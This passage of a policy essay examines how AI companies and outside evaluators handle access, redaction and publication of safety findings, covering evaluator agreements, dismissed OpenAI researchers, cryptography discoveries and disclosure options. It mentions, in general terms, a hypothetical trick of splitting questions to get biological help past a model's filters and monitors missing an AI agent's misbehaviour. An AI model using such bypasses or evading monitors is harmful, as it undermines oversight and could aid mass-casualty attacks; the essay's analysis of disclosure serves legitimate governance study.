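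The Trump administration opposes state laws that regulate AI developers, and Levi and colleagues describe the existing ones as a growing patchwork. The three states' laws differ little so far, so inconsistency is a weak objection to them. The objection would become stronger if each state began to demand its own tests, because evaluators are scarce and a model needs only one thorough examination. A federal law could avoid the duplication, but Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the administration prefers to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

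Desai warns that expensive audits could exclude smaller developers. The revenue threshold already protects them in the three states. Cost is a much weaker objection for the largest companies, and a legal right of access could even save time. Apollo and OpenAI, for example, had no such rule to settle their disagreement about how much Apollo should see.

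## Who may publish what outsiders find in a dangerous model?

Evaluators can get all the access they ask for and still be unable to publish what they find. An academic who tests a public model from an ordinary account usually doesn't need permission to write about it. Evaluators who see unreleased models or internal records generally have to sign an agreement first, and it often gives the company some control over what they publish, so outsiders with more access can end up sharing less of their evidence.

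### Three reasons for secrecy

A company may want to hold back a finding because it would embarrass the company, reveal a trade secret, or help someone do harm.

The risk of harm from publishing a finding grows with the model's capability. Suppose evaluators find a way of wording questions that gets past a model's biological filters. Publishing the wording does little damage if the model has little biological knowledge, but it could help someone kill a great many people if the model could guide a novice through making a pathogen.

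The risk also depends on how much of the finding the evaluators publish. Attackers already assume that filters sometimes fail, so reporting that a particular filter failed tells them little. Publishing the wording that got past it tells them much more. The model's answers are the most dangerous part to publish, because they remain useful to attackers after the company has repaired the filter.

Trade secrets can be hard to separate from safety information. Anthropic gives a model's architecture, cost and size as examples of what outside reviewers must keep confidential, and companies can fairly hide such details from competitors. But competitors would also like to know how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, and that figure helps determine whether the company has crossed its threshold for automated research.

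Embarrassment is the weakest reason for withholding findings, and companies seldom give it. According to Windows Central's summary of a WIRED report, at least two researchers left OpenAI over concerns that it had become too guarded about research that showed AI in a bad light. One of them, the economist Tom Cunningham, told colleagues that the team was turning into an advocacy arm for the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, rejected the criticism in an internal memo. Companies do sometimes publish damaging facts about themselves, as Anthropic did when it disclosed the eleven-month gap in its bioweapon filters.

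A company that wants to hide an embarrassing finding can usually give a more acceptable reason for withholding it. Suppose its monitors missed an AI agent's misbehaviour for three weeks. The company can truthfully say that this is confidential and that an attacker could exploit the gap. Readers who can't see the removed passage can't tell whether the company cut it for those reasons or to avoid embarrassment.

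One useful test of whether a company may block a finding is whether it would have published the same kind of fact if it had been flattering. OpenAI has published a flattering figure for how much internal traffic its monitors cover, so it could hardly call a worse one a trade secret. The test works less well for dangerous capabilities, because a detailed account of how a model succeeded at a dangerous task can help a criminal in a way that an account of a failure can't. That risk may justify withholding the details, but the company would need a separate reason to withhold the model's score.

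### What the agreements allow

Evaluators work under quite different terms, even at the same company. The table compares Anthropic's rule for outside reviewers with the terms of four projects from 2026. One is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The other three took place, or are taking place, at OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of one.

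| Arrangement | Who decides what to remove | What evaluators may say about a redaction | Can the company withhold an unfavourable finding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's rule for reviewers of its Risk Reports | Anthropic redacts its own report; reviewers must keep confidential information out of theirs | Whether they accept the reasons for it, and whether it matters to their disagreements | Not simply for being unfavourable, but a review that the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests may stay private |
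| METR's Frontier Risk Report | METR could publish without the companies' approval | Whether it was important to METR's conclusions | The companies had no veto over the report |
| METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI | OpenAI could remove almost anything nonpublic | How significant it was | Yes, if the finding was not already public |
| Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI | OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information | How it affects the conclusions, and readers' ability to judge them | Not simply for being unfavourable, but OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut the evidence |
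| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI may request the removal of nonpublic information | Whether it meaningfully affected the conclusions | Yes, if it concerns a model that only OpenAI's staff use |

Anthropic lists four grounds for redacting a Risk Report: legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. It says it may have other reasons, so the list doesn't rule out redacting something because it is embarrassing. But Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason for each one. A reviewer who has read the full text can then publicly dispute the reason or criticise how Anthropic behaved during the review. This would make it risky to falsely claim that something must be kept secret, but the policy guarantees a review only for some reports. It also doesn't say who settles a disagreement about whether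 something is confidential.

In the Frontier Risk Report, METR said that, except where the text noted otherwise, no company had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. That is very useful to readers, who would otherwise have to guess how much the missing material matters. But Charnock and colleagues point out that METR did not mark every place where it had removed supporting context, so readers know METR's opinion of the gaps but not where all of them are.

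Charnock and colleagues also describe the much weaker terms of the investigation at OpenAI, where the company could redact any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of the project. METR and Redwood still published a detailed report that explained how significant the redactions were. That was better than the terms guaranteed and is some evidence of good faith on OpenAI's part, but the next evaluator can't rely on getting the same treatment.

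Apollo Research negotiated firmer protection. Its terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, let OpenAI request redactions to protect confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also publicly explain the limits on its work, a right it calls "meta-transparency".

Apollo has less freedom with what it hears from OpenAI's staff, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that nobody read the monitors' warnings for a week. Apollo could publish this if it found the unread warnings in the records. Otherwise it would need OpenAI's confirmation, and if OpenAI declined, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had refused and how this limited Apollo's conclusions. The rule is reasonable because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story,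 but it also lets OpenAI decide whether to confirm the testimony most likely to embarrass it.

Transluce will study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, but its terms bar it from publishing any results about internal-only models. The public knows least about these models, and a company's most capable model may well be one of them. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees OpenAI on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Managers therefore can't hide a bad result from the committee, although the public may never hear of it. Transluce will at least publish what access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed.

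The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter proposes a tighter rule, under which companies could redact only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, and only through a process with a time limit. According to Charnock and colleagues, Dario Amodei has proposed a similar rule that would let a company remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Including "commercially sensitive" is risky, because a company could argue that the phrase covers evidence that a model is unsafe, since such news would hurt sales. The Forum's wording leaves less room for that argument.

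### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Evaluators learn a lot from employees, who have confidentiality duties of their own. At the start of October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety team for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). The three were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

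According to ABC News, OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company denied firing the researchers over safety concerns or for speaking out, and said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". It did not say publicly what the researchers had shared.

The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, accusing the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak reported being fired over communications with METR and said that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The three also feared that OpenAI's statements about their dismissal would discourage colleagues from disagreeing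 openly.

Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule for the sake of safety. Without knowing what the researchers shared, outsiders can't tell whether it would have helped an attacker, helped a competitor or merely embarrassed OpenAI. If the disputed material was for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI already had some protection from publication, because it could redact nonpublic information from METR's report. OpenAI would have a stronger complaint if staff had passed on material that the investigation didn't need.

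### The cryptography findings

In December 2026 the question was whether to publish discoveries that could endanger people who had never used the models. Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages, payments and passwords, and had told the US government about them. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

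The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies' statement, dated 5 December, did not announce a pause.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) objects to slowing the research. She supports careful disclosure but argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

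This is a strong objection to a pause but a much weaker one to keeping particular findings secret for a time. A company can repair a filter within days, but replacing a widely used form of encryption can take years, so publishing a working attack early could do lasting damage. For the same reason, the people who maintain these systems need a warning as soon as possible. A pause would give them no new defences and would protect them only until someone else made the same discoveries.

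The NSA's involvement also shows a problem with leaving these decisions to a government. The agency protects American systems but also breaks foreign codes, so it may have a reason to keep a weakness secret when a bank or hospital would not.

### Between silence and full publication

Evaluators and companies have several options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Suppose evaluators test a new model and conclude that it has crossed a biological threshold. After they fine-tune it, the model helps novices complete a laboratory task that most novices fail. The evaluators also find that splitting up questions in a certain way gets similar help past the filters on the public version. Their full report includes the scores, the method, the trick and the model's answers, along with the fact that the company's staff had known about the trick for two months.

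#### Delayed publication

The evaluators could give the company a fixed period to repair the filter before they describe the trick. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often allow 90 days. A delay suits the trick well because the repair removes most of the danger, but the model's answers would be just as dangerous to publish afterwards.

A 90-day delay is also long for AI models, because the company may have replaced the model before readers learn about the flaw. METR's review of Anthropic's August Risk Report appeared 83 days after the report. Evaluators would do better to delay only the trick and publish their conclusion almost immediately. They might wait a few days if the announcement could attract attackers before the company had any protection. The delay should also end without the company's consent, or the company could block publication indefinitely.

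#### Two versions

The evaluators could write a full report for the company and a shorter one for the public. The public version might give the success rates with and without the model but leave out the laboratory task.

The danger is that the short version leaves a different impression from the full one, as METR found with Anthropic's August report. In the biological example, the short version might truthfully say that the model "provides some help to novices" while the full one showed that the model tripled their success rate.

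METR has a good way of showing later changes. When it updated its review of Anthropic's February Risk Report to reflect expected changes to that report, METR published both the original and the updated review, each with an appendix on the differences.

#### A second reader

An independent reviewer could read the full text and tell the public whether the redacted parts matter. METR did this in 2025 for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR received redacted and unredacted drafts, then obtained more nonpublic evidence in writing and in conversation. Anthropic's report and METR's review were both revised several times as a result. For the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR (2026) again read the unredacted text and described the redactions in the public version.

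In the biological example, the second reader would need to know enough biology to judge whether the model's answers were correct. That reader could also notice if the company had cut the sentence about its staff's two-month silence and called the cut a public safety redaction. A second reader is therefore the best protection against a company hiding embarrassing facts, although each new reader slightly increases the chance of a leak.

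#### Telling only the government

The evaluators could send the full report to a government office and publish nothing. Officials may be able to act on details that would be dangerous to publish, for instance by warning laboratories that supply biological materials. But the public couldn't tell whether officials had acted.

Charnock and colleagues recommend taking particularly serious concerns to a government body after other forms of oversight have failed to address them. If outsiders find that a model gives a working route to a biological weapon, it seems sensible to tell the government much earlier, because the company alone can't protect people from someone who already has the model's answers.

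#### Reporting standards

A standard can specify what a useful report should contain. STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025 after consulting 23 experts, does this for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It covers how a test relates to the threat, how the testers built and scored it, how they brought out the model's abilities, how people performed on the same task, and how the company interpreted the results. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard covers the conditions that evaluators worked under. Transluce will use it to document its access and independence at OpenAI.

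Both standards make omissions easier to notice, though neither specifies what should stay secret. If the biological report gave the novices' success rate with the model but not without it, a reader with STREAM's list would know to ask for the missing figure.

#### Dividing up the finding

These options work best together because the parts of the finding carry very different risks. The table shows one reasonable way to divide the report.

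| Part of the finding | Who should get it, and when | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model crossed the threshold | Everyone, within days | It gives attackers little and may affect decisions about using the model |
| Success rates with and without the model | Everyone, within days | Readers need them to judge the conclusion |
| Fine-tuning brought out the ability | Everyone, within days | Researchers have already published the general method |
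| The trick that gets past the filters | The company at once; everyone, in outline, after a fixed period | The repair removes most of the danger |
| The model's answers | The company, a second reader and a responsible government office | They stay dangerous after the repair |
| Staff knew about the trick for two months | Everyone, once the fixed period ends | It embarrasses the company but doesn't help an attacker |

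Only the model's answers have to stay secret indefinitely. A company that cited public safety to withhold the whole report would therefore be hiding much more than safety required.

### What readers can check without the evidence

Readers can still check parts of a redacted argument. If the evaluators describe their access and the number of tests they ran, readers can judge whether these could support the conclusion. They can also compare a company's public documents with one another, as Zinner did with the three versions of Anthropic's prospectus.

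If the tested model is public, others can try to reproduce a result using whatever the report reveals about the method. They can't do this for an internal model, so redactions are more damaging in reports on internal models.

When readers can't check the evidence, they have to decide whether to trust the reviewers who did, and a reviewer's record helps them decide. METR, for example, agreed with Anthropic's February conclusion about automated research but criticised the argument for it. A reviewer that publishes such criticism is more believable when it later says that a redaction doesn't matter.

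Readers also need to know how many reviews took place. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader is 80% sure a company's redacted conclusion is sound. A competent reviewer endorses a sound conclusion 90% of the time and an unsound one 30% of the time. After one published endorsement, the reader should be about 92% sure, because 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and 0.72 is about 92% of the total, 0.78.

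Now suppose the company commissions three reviews, whose errors are independent, and can block any it dislikes. If the conclusion under review is unsound, at least one reviewer will still endorse it about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). A reader who knows about this practice but sees only one favourable review should be about 86% sure that the conclusion is sound. Learning that the other two reviews were unfavourable should lower that to about 20%.

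| What the reader knows | How sure the reader should be |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the company's own report | 80% |
| The only review was favourable | 92% |
| At least one of three reviews was favourable | 86% |
| One review was favourable and two were not | 20% |

Readers could therefore learn a lot from a public list of reviews, and the list would reveal no secrets. Charnock and colleagues describe an exit clause that would let a developer stop an evaluator from publishing its findings but would still require someone to disclose the project's purpose and dates. They rightly recommend against letting developers block findings at all. But if a company insists on such a clause, readers could at least use the disclosures to count the missing reports.

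Companies could also make it harder to rewrite a secret report later. On the day a company publishes the redacted version, it could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full one, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single word. When the company released the full text, anyone could use the fingerprint to confirm that the text was the original, though not that it was true.

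Until an independent expert sees the evidence, outsiders cannot check some claims, such as the companies' assurance that the cryptographic weaknesses pose no immediate threat. A few cryptographers with no stake in either company could read the findings in confidence and say publicly whether they agree, without describing any attack.
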